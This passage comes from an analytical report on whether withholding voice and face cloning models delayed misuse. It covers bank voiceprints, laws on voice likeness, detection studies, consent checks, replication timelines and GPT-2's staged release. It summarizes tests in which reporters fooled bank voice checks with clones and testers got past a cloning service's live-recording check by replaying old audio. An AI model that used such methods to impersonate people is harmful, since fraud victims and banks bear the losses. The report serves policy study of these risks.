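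The 4chan clips also support a weaker version of the waiting explanation. People began abusing ElevenLabs within a week of its launch, which suggests that many had already wanted a convincing voice cloner that was easy to use. If a large company had opened a similar free service a few months earlier, much of that abuse would probably have started earlier too. So withholding may have delayed casual misuse only until the first good public website appeared, rather than until open models matched the withheld ones.

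The best direct evidence is for commercial products, because both firm identifications point to ElevenLabs. But investigators are also more likely to identify a commercial tool, because hosted services have account and payment records that don't exist when someone runs an open model at home. Suppose 100 frauds were committed, half with commercial services and half with open models, and investigators identified the tool in ten of the commercial cases and two of the others. Commercial services would then account for 10 of the 12 known cases, or 83 percent, even though they were used in only half of the frauds.

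The evidence that people misused open models is strong for sexual fakes, as Cui and colleagues' 4chan data showed, although huge numbers of people also made sexualized images with Grok. The evidence is weaker for voice fakes, where it comes from the Harris clip and Microsoft's unexplained statement about "widespread misuse" of VibeVoice. No public evidence firmly connects a major voice fraud to an open model, but most of these frauds have not been firmly connected to a commercial model either.

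Commercial and open tools can also overlap. If 101soundboard does run on Tortoise, its customers are using an open model through a commercial website. The website could block certain names or keep records, but if it shut down, someone else could open another site with the same weights.

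## Whether the time was used and whether restraint became a norm

Withholding a voice cloner prevents more harm if other people use the delay to prepare. When OpenAI announced its Voice Engine preview in March 2024, it called for four kinds of preparation: phasing out voice authentication at banks, exploring policies to protect people's voices, teaching the public what AI can fake, and speeding up work on tracing where recordings come from. By late 2026, lawmakers had done the most, although some had started before OpenAI asked. Several large banks still used voice authentication.

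### Voice passwords at banks

A bank that uses voice authentication turns a sample of the customer's speech into a voiceprint and compares later calls with it. Voice cloners are unusually well suited to beating this check because researchers generally use the same kind of software to calculate a cloner's speaker-similarity score. Raising that score therefore also makes the cloner better at fooling such checks.

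Banks had warning well before 2024. In 2023, reporters from Vice and The Wall Street Journal used cloned voices to get past banks' voice checks. That May, Senator Sherrod Brown, then chair of the Senate Banking Committee, asked six large American banks what they were doing about voice cloning, according to Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics*.

In November 2024, eight months after OpenAI's request, the BBC tested banks' voice checks again. In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, the reporter Shari Vahl describes having her voice cloned from a radio interview and playing the words "my voice is my password" over the phone. Her two banks, Santander and Halifax, both accepted the clone, even when she played it through an ordinary iPad. She called from her registered number, so a thief would have needed her unlocked phone or a way to fake the number, which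 she didn't test. She stopped after logging in, but criminals can use what they learn at that stage, because a caller who knows a customer's recent transactions can easily pass for the bank.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the warning at a Federal Reserve conference on July 22, 2025. He said AI had "fully defeated" the voiceprint and that accepting one was "a crazy thing to still be doing", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive ‘fraud crisis’* (2025). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's top banking supervisor, replied that they might think about working together on the problem.

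Many customers could still use the method a year later. As of June 2026, Chase's *Security as unique as your voice* offered it to most customers and announced plans to extend it to more products. AIB's *Voice ID FAQs* invited customers of the Irish bank to enroll with the same sentence that Vahl's clone had used. In August 2026, Halifax's *Voice ID* still told customers that nobody else could use the service on their behalf, because each voice is unique. Halifax customers can also transfer money and pay bills through its automated phone line. The Australian Tax Office also used voiceprints, according to its *Privacy notice* (2026). Four institutions are too few to show what most banks do, but OpenAI's request was far from fulfilled.

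Some of the resistance came from companies with a commercial interest in voice authentication. ValidSoft's *Security Implications of OpenAI's Voice Engine* (2024), published less than two weeks after OpenAI's post, called the idea of abandoning the technology misguided. Santander and Halifax made a better argument, telling Vahl that voice ID was safer than asking customers for information they know. Santander also said it had seen no fraud resulting from voice ID. Criminals can buy or guess the answers to many security questions, so replacing voiceprints with those questions might not help.

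Banks have mostly responded by adding other checks. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes banks combining a voiceprint with a PIN, a security question, or signals such as a new device or an unusual way of typing. Whether this is enough depends on how strong the other checks are. Suppose a PIN stops 95 of every 100 impostors, and a voice clone passes the voice check nine times in ten. If the two checks fail independently, adding the voice check cuts the number of successful impostors only from 5 to 4.5 per 100. The voice check still helps against thieves who have no clone, but the bank shouldn't count it as a full second layer.

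The same article reports a survey of 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment companies in March and April 2025. A third said they had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their procedures, 47 percent were preparing, and 20 percent had no formal plan. Some of those changes may well be useful, but the survey doesn't show how many institutions dropped voiceprints.

Ending voice passwords would also leave criminals other ways to commit fraud with AI. Which? reports in *Scammers use AI voice cloning to make fraudulent payments* that British trading-standards officials have warned about callers who ask people questions, clone their voices from the answers and use the clones to set up direct debits. McConvey's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (October 2026) reports that criminals used AI impersonation to steal €95 million from the bank Fideuram.

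### Laws on copied voices

Governments acted on voices and likenesses from several directions:

| Measure | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US robocall ruling | The FCC counted AI voices as "artificial" under a 1991 law that restricts automated calls | Issued and effective February 8, 2024 |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Protects a person's voice, including imitations of it, against unauthorized commercial use | Signed March 21, 2024; in force since July 1, 2024 |
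| Take It Down Act (US) | Makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without consent, including fakes | Signed May 19, 2025; websites' removal duties began a year later |
| NO FAKES bill (US) | Would give people a national right over digital copies of their voice and likeness | Introduced July 2024 and again April 2025; neither chamber had passed it by the end of 2025 |
| EU AI Act, labelling duties | Developers must mark synthetic media in a form software can read, and people who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it | Adopted 2024, with a start date of August 2, 2026 |

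Two of these measures came before OpenAI's post of March 29, 2024, so the post can't have prompted them. The FCC ruled 18 days after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. It had opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls the previous November, which probably helped it move quickly. Tennessee, home to much of the country-music industry, acted after fake songs in the voices of famous singers had alarmed musicians.

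The robocall ruling gives limited protection to the person imitated, because it generally requires callers to get consent from the person who receives the call, not from the person whose voice they copy. In June 2025, in a case about unwanted faxes, the Supreme Court also decided that federal trial courts don't have to accept the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 law in private lawsuits. The ruling therefore no longer settles whether a cloned voice is artificial in those lawsuits, though a judge may well agree that it is.

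The ELVIS Act goes further by also covering companies that distribute a tool whose main purpose is to copy particular people's voices or likenesses without permission. A general voice cloner has many legitimate uses, so its developer could argue that the law doesn't apply. That argument would be harder to make if the product didn't check for consent.

The Take It Down Act requires websites to remove reported images within 48 hours. It addresses the misuse for which there is the strongest evidence that open models were used, but it covers only visual material, so it doesn't apply to fake phone calls or audio-only sexual recordings.

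Ordinary people had fewer new protections against fraudsters impersonating them. In its *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (March 2025), the nonprofit Consumer Reports was still asking the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to finish a rule against impersonating individuals. Fraud was already illegal, so a specific rule could mainly help the agency pursue impersonators and recover money. Consumer Reports also wanted action against companies that knowingly helped impersonators.

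The EU's duties cover the widest range of media, but they rely on cooperation from the people who make it. A film studio will probably label a synthetic actor, but a fraudster won't do the same for a fake finance director. The duty on developers could help a little more, because an honest company's software might mark the output even when a dishonest customer uses it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving developers of systems already on the market more time to add these marks. Julia Jakimenko (2026), in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, complained that the act lacks needed rules on verifying identity.

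These laws seem to have come more from particular scandals and industries than from any developer's decision to withhold a model. Extra time could still have helped lawmakers, since ElevenLabs had opened voice cloning to the public a year before the earliest of these laws.

### What listeners can hear

OpenAI wanted the public to understand that recordings might be fake. Experiments on cloned voices show that advising people to listen carefully is not enough.

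Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, recorded 220 Americans and cloned each voice with ElevenLabs' instant service, using the speaker's answers to just two prompts. They recruited 604 listeners for two tests. In one, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices were artificial.

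| What the listeners heard | Typical (median) share judged to be the same person |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% |
| Real recordings of two people with similar voices | 11% |

The low figure for different speakers shows that listeners weren't just calling every pair a match. They could tell similar people apart fairly well but usually accepted the clone.

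The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. This time they knew what to look for and had heard two examples of each kind. They correctly identified 67.4 percent of the real voices and 60.8 percent of the clones, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. About a fifth did no better than chance on the clones. Longer clips and unscripted speech made the task easier. The clips averaged only about five seconds, so clones may be somewhat easier to detect in phone calls.

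Accuracy like this would be of little use in a call center. Suppose an employee who hears voices as well as these listeners takes 750 calls, one of them from a clone. The employee would wrongly suspect

749 × (1 − 0.674) ≈ 244

genuine callers, and would still miss the clone 39 percent of the time.

Earlier experiments had found accuracy of 70 to 80 percent. Barrington and colleagues point out that those studies did not use the best commercial cloners. The decline may therefore partly reflect better clones, but the speakers, sentences and listeners also differed.

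A smaller British experiment gave listeners even fewer cues. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, compared 40 real voices with ElevenLabs clones made from about four minutes of speech each. They removed breaths, background noise and obvious errors from all the clips. Fifty people rated how real each voice sounded, from 0 to 100, and then classified it as human or AI-generated. The researchers found that clones can sound as real as human voices. They found no sign that clones sound more real, although other researchers have found this effect with artificial faces. Listeners also judged the clones more dominant than the human speakers. The team collected its data in October 2024, so the results may understate what newer models can do.

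Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) reports a listening test of the company's own model. Listeners in 11 languages preferred the synthetic voice in 45.5 percent of 2,222 comparisons and the human recording in 44 percent, with the rest tied. The gap is about 33 answers, which chance could easily produce. Microsoft asked listeners which voice they preferred, not which was human, and someone might like a polished synthetic voice and still recognize it immediately as synthetic.

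None of these experiments measured whether the public had become better informed since 2024, but they suggest that public education should teach people to verify callers rather than judge their voices. Telling people to listen for a robotic tone could make them trust a good clone more, whereas hanging up and calling a known number works however good the voice is. The actor James Nesbitt let an expert clone his voice for a Starling Bank awareness campaign, which encouraged families to agree on a secret phrase that they could use without having to recognize a fake voice.

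### Tracing recordings

OpenAI's remaining request was for better ways to trace the origin of sound and video. Anat Goldstein and Sattar, who both work for a company that sells fraud analysis, report in *The voice fraud threat to banking* (2026) that banks were still only exploring audio watermarks in August 2026. They also report that detectors that do well in the laboratory often lose accuracy on ordinary phone calls, as ElevenLabs' detector did with the Biden recording.

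They suggest that if legitimate cloning services all marked their output, a missing watermark could become a reason to investigate a call. I doubt this would help much on the phone, because genuine customers' voices have no watermark either, so nearly every call would lack one. A watermark is more useful for tracing a suspicious recording to a particular service, which can then look for the account responsible. Someone using an open model can avoid leaving a watermark.

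Checking where a call comes from may be more promising than checking the voice. The FCC found the man behind the Biden calls through phone records. Goldstein and Sattar describe phone networks that verify a caller's identity before anyone answers, and say that nearly all British subscribers have such a system. It would not expose a cloned voice on a call from a stolen phone, but it could make false caller IDs less useful.

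### Consent checks from 2025 to 2026

Companies could also have used the time to agree on how to offer voice cloning. In March 2025, a year after OpenAI proposed checking that speakers had consented, Consumer Reports tested six companies for such checks by trying to clone an employee's voice from existing audio.

Four of the six companies, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, only asked the tester to tick a box or make a similar declaration, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got around this by playing an old one from a computer, NBC Miami reported. Descript required a spoken consent statement, which was the most effective check of the six, although another company's cloner could presumably forge it. Claburn reported in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT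 and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account.

In 2026 two much larger companies launched cloning products with stricter rules. xAI's *Custom Voices* announced a two-stage check in May. The speaker reads a phrase aloud, and software transcribes it to confirm the wording. An encoder like the one in Google's 2018 voice cloner then checks that the same person speaks in that clip and the longer voice sample. Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) requires customers to apply for access and, once approved, to upload a recorded consent statement from the speaker along with the voice sample.

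| Product | Who could clone a voice | Evidence of consent |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo (2025) | Account holders | The user's own declaration |
| Resemble AI (2025) | Account holders | A live recording, which the testers faked |
| Descript (2025) | Account holders | A spoken consent statement |
| xAI Custom Voices (2026) | Users in the US, except Illinois | A spoken phrase and a voice comparison |
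| Microsoft MAI-Voice-2 (2026) | Approved applicants | A recorded consent statement |

The table is a little unfair to the start-ups, because Consumer Reports tried to defeat their checks, while the entries for xAI and Microsoft rest on the companies' own strong claims. Microsoft says that "no unlicensed voice cloning is possible", but doesn't say in its model card whether anyone compares the voice in the consent statement with the voice in the sample.

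xAI says users can't clone an existing recording or somebody else's voice. Yet its developer documentation, also called *Custom Voices*, describes a separate route for large business customers, who can upload an audio file directly. As of October 2026 the page didn't mention a consent phrase for that route. xAI may check these customers in some other way, such as through their contracts.

A cloned voice could also pass a consent check that asks the speaker to read a phrase. Vahl's banks accepted her clone because it said the right words in the right voice, and such a check relies on the same two things. The check still blocks people who have no other cloning tool.

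Users of a downloadable model can remove a consent check. The Register quotes Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, acknowledging that open models complicate the problem. She still thought it worthwhile to press American companies to do better. The known cases support her view, since the celebrity clips on 4chan and the Biden robocall both came from a hosted service that had no spoken consent check.

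By 2026, large companies that sell voice cloning had something like a norm that customers should supply evidence of the speaker's consent. Withholding the technology had not become a norm, since OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI all offered cloning to at least some customers by that autumn.

### Why companies began asking for consent

Withholding earlier models could have encouraged this norm, but so could scandals, privacy laws and the fear of lawsuits. The companies haven't published their internal reasoning, so the evidence is mostly timing and who adopted the checks.

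Scandals clearly changed some companies' behavior, but did not always lead them to check for consent. ElevenLabs tightened its rules after the abuse on 4chan in 2023, but two years later it still asked Consumer Reports only for a declaration. xAI launched its much stricter check about four months after regulators began investigating Grok's sexualized images, and that experience probably played a part. But OpenAI and Microsoft adopted spoken consent without a comparable scandal over their own voice products.

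xAI's exclusion of Illinois points to biometric law. An Illinois statute from 2008 requires companies to give written notice and get consent before they collect a voiceprint, and it lets people sue for damages themselves. *Verizon Voice ID*, a page on ClassAction.org updated in March 2026, shows how actively lawyers use it. They were recruiting Illinois residents who had enrolled in Verizon's voice authentication, a service meant to protect customers. xAI doesn't explain the exclusion, but the technology site Enterprise DNA attributes it to the state's biometric rules, which seems very likely.

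Individuals' ability to sue may matter more than the rule. Texas also restricts the collection of voiceprints, but only its attorney general can enforce that law, and xAI did not exclude Texas. The Illinois law may discourage the consent check, because comparing two recordings of a speaker means creating something very like a voiceprint. The Illinois law also can't fully explain why xAI asks for consent in the states where it sells the product.

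Other kinds of liability apply more widely. In *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, Consumer Reports argues that products with minimal safeguards may already violate consumer-protection laws. Gedye pointed to the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and to similar state laws. A large company has more money to lose in such a case than a start-up does, and it also risks its reputation in other businesses. This fits the table, where the big companies have stricter checks than most of the small ones. If OpenAI's restraint had been enough to set a norm, more of the start-ups would probably have followed it by March 2025.

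One can still reasonably argue that early restraint supplied the template for later consent checks. In 2024, when most of its competitors relied on a declaration from the user, OpenAI described the kind of check it thought a cloning service should have. In December 2025 it began selling cloning with a fixed consent phrase and a speaker comparison. xAI's product, released five months later, has nearly the same two steps. By withholding cloning until it had such a check, OpenAI also made it harder for another large company to argue that a tick box was the best anyone could do.

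But Lyrebird had already used this template in 2017, when it opened its service to the public and made users read set phrases. Microsoft also already had a review process for custom voices and avatars, which it reused for MAI-Voice-2. OpenAI could have published the same proposal, or launched a product with the same check, without first withholding the function for so long. OpenAI also proposed a no-go list, but neither xAI nor Microsoft mentions one in its description of its safeguards. My best guess is that OpenAI's example made spoken consent a more obvious choice for large companies, but that they chose it mainly because of the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity.

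## What made the delays short or long

People who wanted a downloadable substitute for a withheld voice or face model waited from a day to almost four years, but those willing to use a commercial service usually didn't have to wait.

### The cases side by side

The last column gives two upper limits on the delay, in months. The first is for someone who would accept a commercial service, and the second is for someone who needed a program to download. Both assume that the developer would otherwise have released the system on the day of its announcement. A dash means there is no reliable date.

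| System and date announced | Held back | Published | First commercial substitute | First open code | First open match in quality | Upper limits: service / download |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face2Face, June 2016 | Code | Paper | – | 2017 (rough imitation) | – | – / 46 |
| Adobe VoCo, November 2016 | Program | Demonstration | Lyrebird, 2017 | June 2019 | – | 13 / 31 |
| Google's voice cloner, June 2018 | Code, weights, some training data | Paper | Already available | June 2019 | – | 0 / 12 |
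| Samsung's face animator, May 2019 | Code | Paper | – | Within months | – | – / 7 |
| Tortoise, April 2022 | Training details, one component | Weights, later a paper | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | Early 2023 | Early 2023 | 9 / 10 |
| VALL-E, January 2023 | Weights, training code | Paper | ElevenLabs, same month | January 2023 | July 2024 at the latest | 0 / 18 |
| Voicebox, June 2023 | Weights, code | Paper | Already available | October 2024 | October 2024 | 0 / 16 |
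| Voice Engine, March 2024 | Cloning function | Brief description | Already available | Other designs already open | – | 0 / 6 |
| VASA-1, April 2024 | Weights, code | Paper | Already available | November 2024 | – | 0 / 9 |
| VALL-E 2 and E2 TTS, June 2024 | Weights, code | Papers | Already available | October 2024 | October 2024 | 0 / 4 |
| OmniHuman-1, February 2025 | Weights, code | Paper | – | May 2025 | – | – / under 4 |
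| VibeVoice-Large, withdrawn September 2025 | Weights and code, after ten days online | Nearly everything | Already available | Same day | Same day | 0 / 1 day |

Some of these limits are less certain than others. Face2Face was a laboratory prototype, so its 46 months greatly overstate the likely delay. Lyrebird's consent check would have stopped many impersonators, so for them the first number in the VoCo and Google rows is probably too low. OpenAI built Voice Engine long before announcing it. Counting from late 2022 would raise its limits to three months for a service and about two years for a download as good as F5-TTS, or about one year for people satisfied with XTTS-v2. The date for VALL-E is based on CosyVoice, an open model with better published scores for both word errors and similarity. People satisfied with cruder open tools, such as Tortoise or SadTalker, often did not have to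 wait.

Sora 2, Seedance 2.0 and Grok are not in the table because their makers restricted one use of a public product, and people could already download image or video models without those restrictions.

### Four possible explanations

A withheld system might be easy to replace because its developer published a detailed paper, the training data were public, training was cheap, or rivals already had something similar.

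| System | Detailed paper | Enough public data | Low computing cost | Rivals close | Months to a download |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoCo | No | – | – | Yes | 31 |
| Google's voice cloner | Yes | Not for full quality | Yes | Yes | 12 |
| VALL-E | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18 |
| Voicebox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 16 |
| Voice Engine | No | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | 6 |
| VASA-1 | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | 9 |
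| VALL-E 2 and E2 TTS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |

Close rivals explain the zeros in the commercial column much better than published papers do. VoCo and Voice Engine are the most useful cases for separating the two effects, because both had close rivals but neither came with a detailed paper when it was announced. Lyrebird followed VoCo within months, using a different technique from Adobe's, and ElevenLabs was selling voice cloning before the public had heard of Voice Engine.

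Papers matter more for open copies. F5-TTS built on Microsoft's E2 TTS paper, which simplified Meta's Voicebox. But a good paper doesn't guarantee a quick copy. Jemine observed that Google's 2018 paper mostly combined three earlier Google designs. Programmers had already posted open versions of all three, yet in May 2019 he could find no open version of the combination.

The papers also left out some of the engineering. Jemine had to guess what one layer of Google's encoder was. Most open versions of WaveNet, the vocoder Google used, produced at most 172 sound samples per second, while Google's own version produced 8,000. One second of speech at the quality Jemine used needs 16,000 samples, which would have taken most open versions at least 93 seconds to generate and Google's version two. Jemine avoided the problem by using a newer vocoder design.

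Private training data probably slowed the people trying to catch up. Jemine had Google's paper but not its voice-search recordings, and nobody showed that his copy matched the original. ByteDance trained Seed-TTS on several million hours of speech, and open models came close to its voice similarity only in 2026, though ByteDance may have had other advantages too. E2 TTS needed only public audiobooks, and an open model matched it in four months.

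The effect of computing cost on the delays is hard to test because the cost was low in nearly every case where it is known. At cheap rental prices, the final training runs of F5-TTS and VASA-1 would each have cost a few thousand dollars at most. A comparison with text models suggests that cost alone doesn't determine the delay. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) puts the computing cost of GPT-3 at $4.6 million or more, about 1,700 times the low estimate for F5-TTS. Yet an equally good text model with downloadable weights took 23 months to appear, only seven months longer than the open model that matched Voicebox. Far more money was available for copying GPT-3, which may have offset the higher cost.

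VALL-E, Voicebox and E2 TTS had all four conditions in their favor, but their waits ranged from four to 18 months, so those conditions can't explain the differences among them. One difference was the design, which Microsoft and then the F5-TTS team made easier to train. Another was whether a capable team wanted to share its work. Microsoft didn't release its rebuilt Voicebox, and the programmer lifeiteng refused to share good weights for VALL-E. But in August 2023, other volunteers released trained weights for their version of VALL-E X, Microsoft's multilingual extension of VALL-E.

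With so few cases, even the clearer patterns are tentative. The newer systems had shorter delays, but between 2016 and 2025 computers, datasets and model designs all improved and more people worked on these systems, so it is hard to tell which change shortened the delays.

### When one release is enough

A withheld ability stays unavailable only as long as every team that can provide it holds back. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this is a problem even if everyone means well. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everybody, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. Some will be too optimistic and others too pessimistic, and because it takes only one person to act, the most optimistic person decides the outcome.

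If N developers each have a probability p of releasing a model, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With ten developers who each have a 10 percent chance of releasing, this is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

If ten developers each independently have a 10 percent chance of releasing a model, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 65 percent. If one developer decides never to release it, that chance falls only to 61 percent. To bring it down to 10 percent, every developer would have to lower its own chance to about 1 percent.

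Bostrom and colleagues derive p from errors of judgment. Suppose a release would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1, and each developer's estimate of that value is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer then has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging the release worthwhile. With four developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50 percent.

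One remedy is for each developer to require stronger evidence before releasing a model when more developers could release it. In the paper's analysis, a lone developer who is otherwise neutral should release whenever the estimated value of doing so is above zero. With four developers, each should release only if its own estimate is at least 1. Developers could also share their evidence, though that may be risky if the evidence explains how to build the model.

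This model only partly describes real developers. They also care about money and reputation, which could make them more willing to release than purely altruistic developers. They also don't decide independently, because once one good voice cloner is public, the next team can reasonably argue that its own adds little. And the unilateralist's curse applies only if the release is harmful. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the general suspicion of people who act alone. Someone who thinks open voice cloning helps patients and researchers more than it helps fraudsters could see the F5-TTS team as correcting other developers' excessive caution.

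Even so, the arithmetic fits the download column well. Several teams that could have released an open model chose not to, which delayed open access only until another team released one.

### How falling costs bring in more developers

The number of developers in that calculation grows as training gets cheaper. If each developer has a 10 percent chance of releasing a model, the chance of at least one release is 27 percent with three developers and 96 percent with 30.

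Pilz and colleagues trace falling costs to two sources: a dollar buys more computation each year, and better methods need less computation for the same result. They write this as

performance = A(H(money))

where H turns money into computation and A turns computation into performance. In image recognition, processors gave twice as much computation per dollar about every two years, and the computation needed for a fixed accuracy halved about every nine months. If both trends continued steadily, the cost would fall each year by a factor of

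2^(12/24) × 2^(12/9) ≈ 3.6

A training run that cost $1 million would then cost about $280,000 after one year and $22,000 after three.

This lets more people afford any given ability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and lets the same budget buy a better model, which they call the performance effect. Companies with the largest budgets therefore usually reach a new ability first. Smaller companies get it later, and eventually so do individuals and academic groups. By then, the leaders have normally moved on to something better.

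But the leaders can't stay far ahead if there is little left to improve. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling and give the example of recognizing handwritten digits, which software has done almost perfectly for decades. Imitating a voice from a short sample may be approaching a similar ceiling. Chen and colleagues at Microsoft reported in June 2024 that VALL-E 2 had reached human parity. That result was weaker than it sounded, but a fraudster gains little from further improvement once a victim believes the voice. A ceiling would help explain why open models took 18 months to match VALL-E but only four to match VALL-E 2.

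If the access effect means only cheaper processors, it fits the voice cases less well. Jemine trained his synthesizer on four graphics processors, and Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on 16, so many organizations could already afford the hardware. Better methods mattered more. The F5-TTS team's smaller model, trained on about a hundredth as much data as VALL-E, beat it on voice similarity.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone benefits equally from better methods, then point out that secrecy can prevent this. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Microsoft and Meta could also have slowed the spread of their voice methods by keeping them secret, but that probably would not have slowed people who were satisfied with ElevenLabs.

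### The reach of a famous company

All these numbers are seriously limited because they measure when a tool became available, not how many people used it. Installing an open model takes skill and patience. An easy version from a famous company might have reached millions of people who would never have looked for an alternative. If so, withholding could have prevented far more misuse than a short replication lag suggests.

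Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a mathematical version of this point. Let q be the usefulness of a model to some group, and λ the yearly rate at which members of that group would find a substitute. The ability that an immediate release adds, measured t years later, is on average

q · e^(−λt)

Commey uses an illustrative value of 0.95 per year for λ, the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find an alternative to the withheld model. After one year, the release adds about 39 percent (e^(−0.95)) of the model's usefulness to them, because most would have found an alternative by then. Casual misusers might hardly search, so their λ would be close to zero and the release would add nearly 100 percent.

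Commey also compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model behind controlled access was best in 2.5 percent of the combinations with the least casual misuse and in 38.2 percent of those with the most. These percentages depend heavily on the chosen ranges, and none of the rates come from measurements of voice or face models.

The objection is largely right about casual abuse. Grok's users made enormous numbers of sexualized images, although free image models had existed for years. Microsoft also reported misuse of VibeVoice within about ten days of its release, when people could already download other voice cloners. The zero for Voice Engine is therefore probably the most misleading number in the table, because OpenAI could have offered voice cloning to ChatGPT's huge audience.

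This argument is less convincing for most of the other systems. Microsoft and Meta would probably have released VALL-E and Voicebox as files for researchers rather than as features of Windows or Facebook. ElevenLabs had also made cloning easy by January 2023. After that, a release by a better-known company would mainly have added users who weren't motivated enough to search for a voice-cloning website. Organized fraudsters presumably are, so the dates remain a reasonable guide for them.

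### Demonstrations as advertising

Critics can also make the opposite charge, that companies made substitutes appear sooner by publishing impressive samples without a usable model, which gave ambitious programmers an obvious project. Some direct evidence supports this. Jemine called Google's results impressive, noted that they had no public implementation, and set out to provide one. Programmers also began rebuilding VALL-E within days of Microsoft's paper.

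Researchers sometimes suggested what to try next. Wang and colleagues wrote that more data and larger models could almost solve the problem of cloning a new voice, and proposed making VALL-E faster by generating all the sound codes in parallel. Meta, Microsoft and the F5-TTS team later built voice cloners that generate a whole passage at once, though they may well have thought of this without the suggestion.

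The case that withheld models prompted others to build substitutes is much weaker for commercial products. ElevenLabs opened its service in the same month as the VALL-E paper, too soon to have built it in response. Scientific American linked Lyrebird's work to WaveNet, DeepMind's 2016 neural speech system, rather than to VoCo.

Open copies probably result more from published papers than from demonstrations. VoCo's demonstration was famous, but no open copy of it was widely used. Google's research paper was less publicized, yet it led to an open copy that thousands of people bookmarked.

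### Systems withheld in silence

The table includes only developers who said something publicly about their models, so it would leave out a company that built a voice cloner in 2017 and kept it secret for fear of fraud. Such a company would have given its rivals neither a paper nor proof that the idea worked, so its secrecy may have delayed misuse longer than withholding did in any of the known cases. The table could therefore make withholding look less effective than it is.

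Bostrom and colleagues give an example from nuclear physics. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat realized splitting uranium might allow an enormously powerful bomb, and at first he resolved to tell no one. Other scientists may have done the same. Historians know about Rotblat's silence because he broke it after the war began and told colleagues in Britain.

If OpenAI had kept offering only Voice Engine's preset voices, outsiders might never have learned that the model could copy anyone's voice. Pilz and colleagues noted in 2023 that leading developers had become reluctant to share basic details of their models, so recent cases may be more likely to be missing from this report than older ones.

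The missing cases may not all have been successes. A company may have shelved a cloner because it worked badly or had no market, and a rival may have released something better the next month. Criminals can also build or buy tools secretly. If some had a good private voice cloner before the first public one, withholding delayed them by even less than the dates suggest.

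## What carries over to the staged release of other dangerous capabilities

Voice and face models were easy to rebuild from published papers, and many of the banks that could have used the extra time to prepare for cloned voices did little. Developers have also held back models that write text and models that find security flaws in software. Some of these are much harder to rebuild, and the people they threaten may be better able to protect themselves.

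### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained four sizes and feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, so at first it published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

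Larger versions generally wrote better, so OpenAI could see what people did with a small one before it released the next. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company also wanted time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the nine months. Four academic partners studied the model. One of them, Cornell University, looked at how easily its text fooled people and found diminishing returns from larger versions. In May OpenAI also published samples from all four sizes, including the two it was still withholding, so that others could use the samples to train detectors.

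Meanwhile, students in Munich and at Brown University independently rebuilt GPT-2. Connor Leahy, in Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking with researchers. The Brown students published theirs before OpenAI released the full model, partly to show that it could be rebuilt. The software company Salesforce also released its own large language model.

OpenAI's report found "minimal evidence of misuse". The company had monitored online forums and seen some talk of misuse, which it attributed to press coverage. That talk had declined by May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not easily observe states or skilled criminals. They also wrote that secrecy was no longer workable, because motivated people could rebuild the model from what OpenAI had already published.

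This is weak evidence that the staging prevented harm. Hardly anyone seems to have misused the smaller versions either, and GPT-2's writing may have been too poor to be worth misusing. Solaiman and colleagues noted that it was still hard to make a language model produce convincing messages consistently without a person checking them. The episode does show that a company can widen access in steps, publish what it learns along the way and finish on a reasonable schedule.

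A staged release also depends on keeping the weights secret between stages. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, according to Solaiman.

### Whether defenders can fix the weakness

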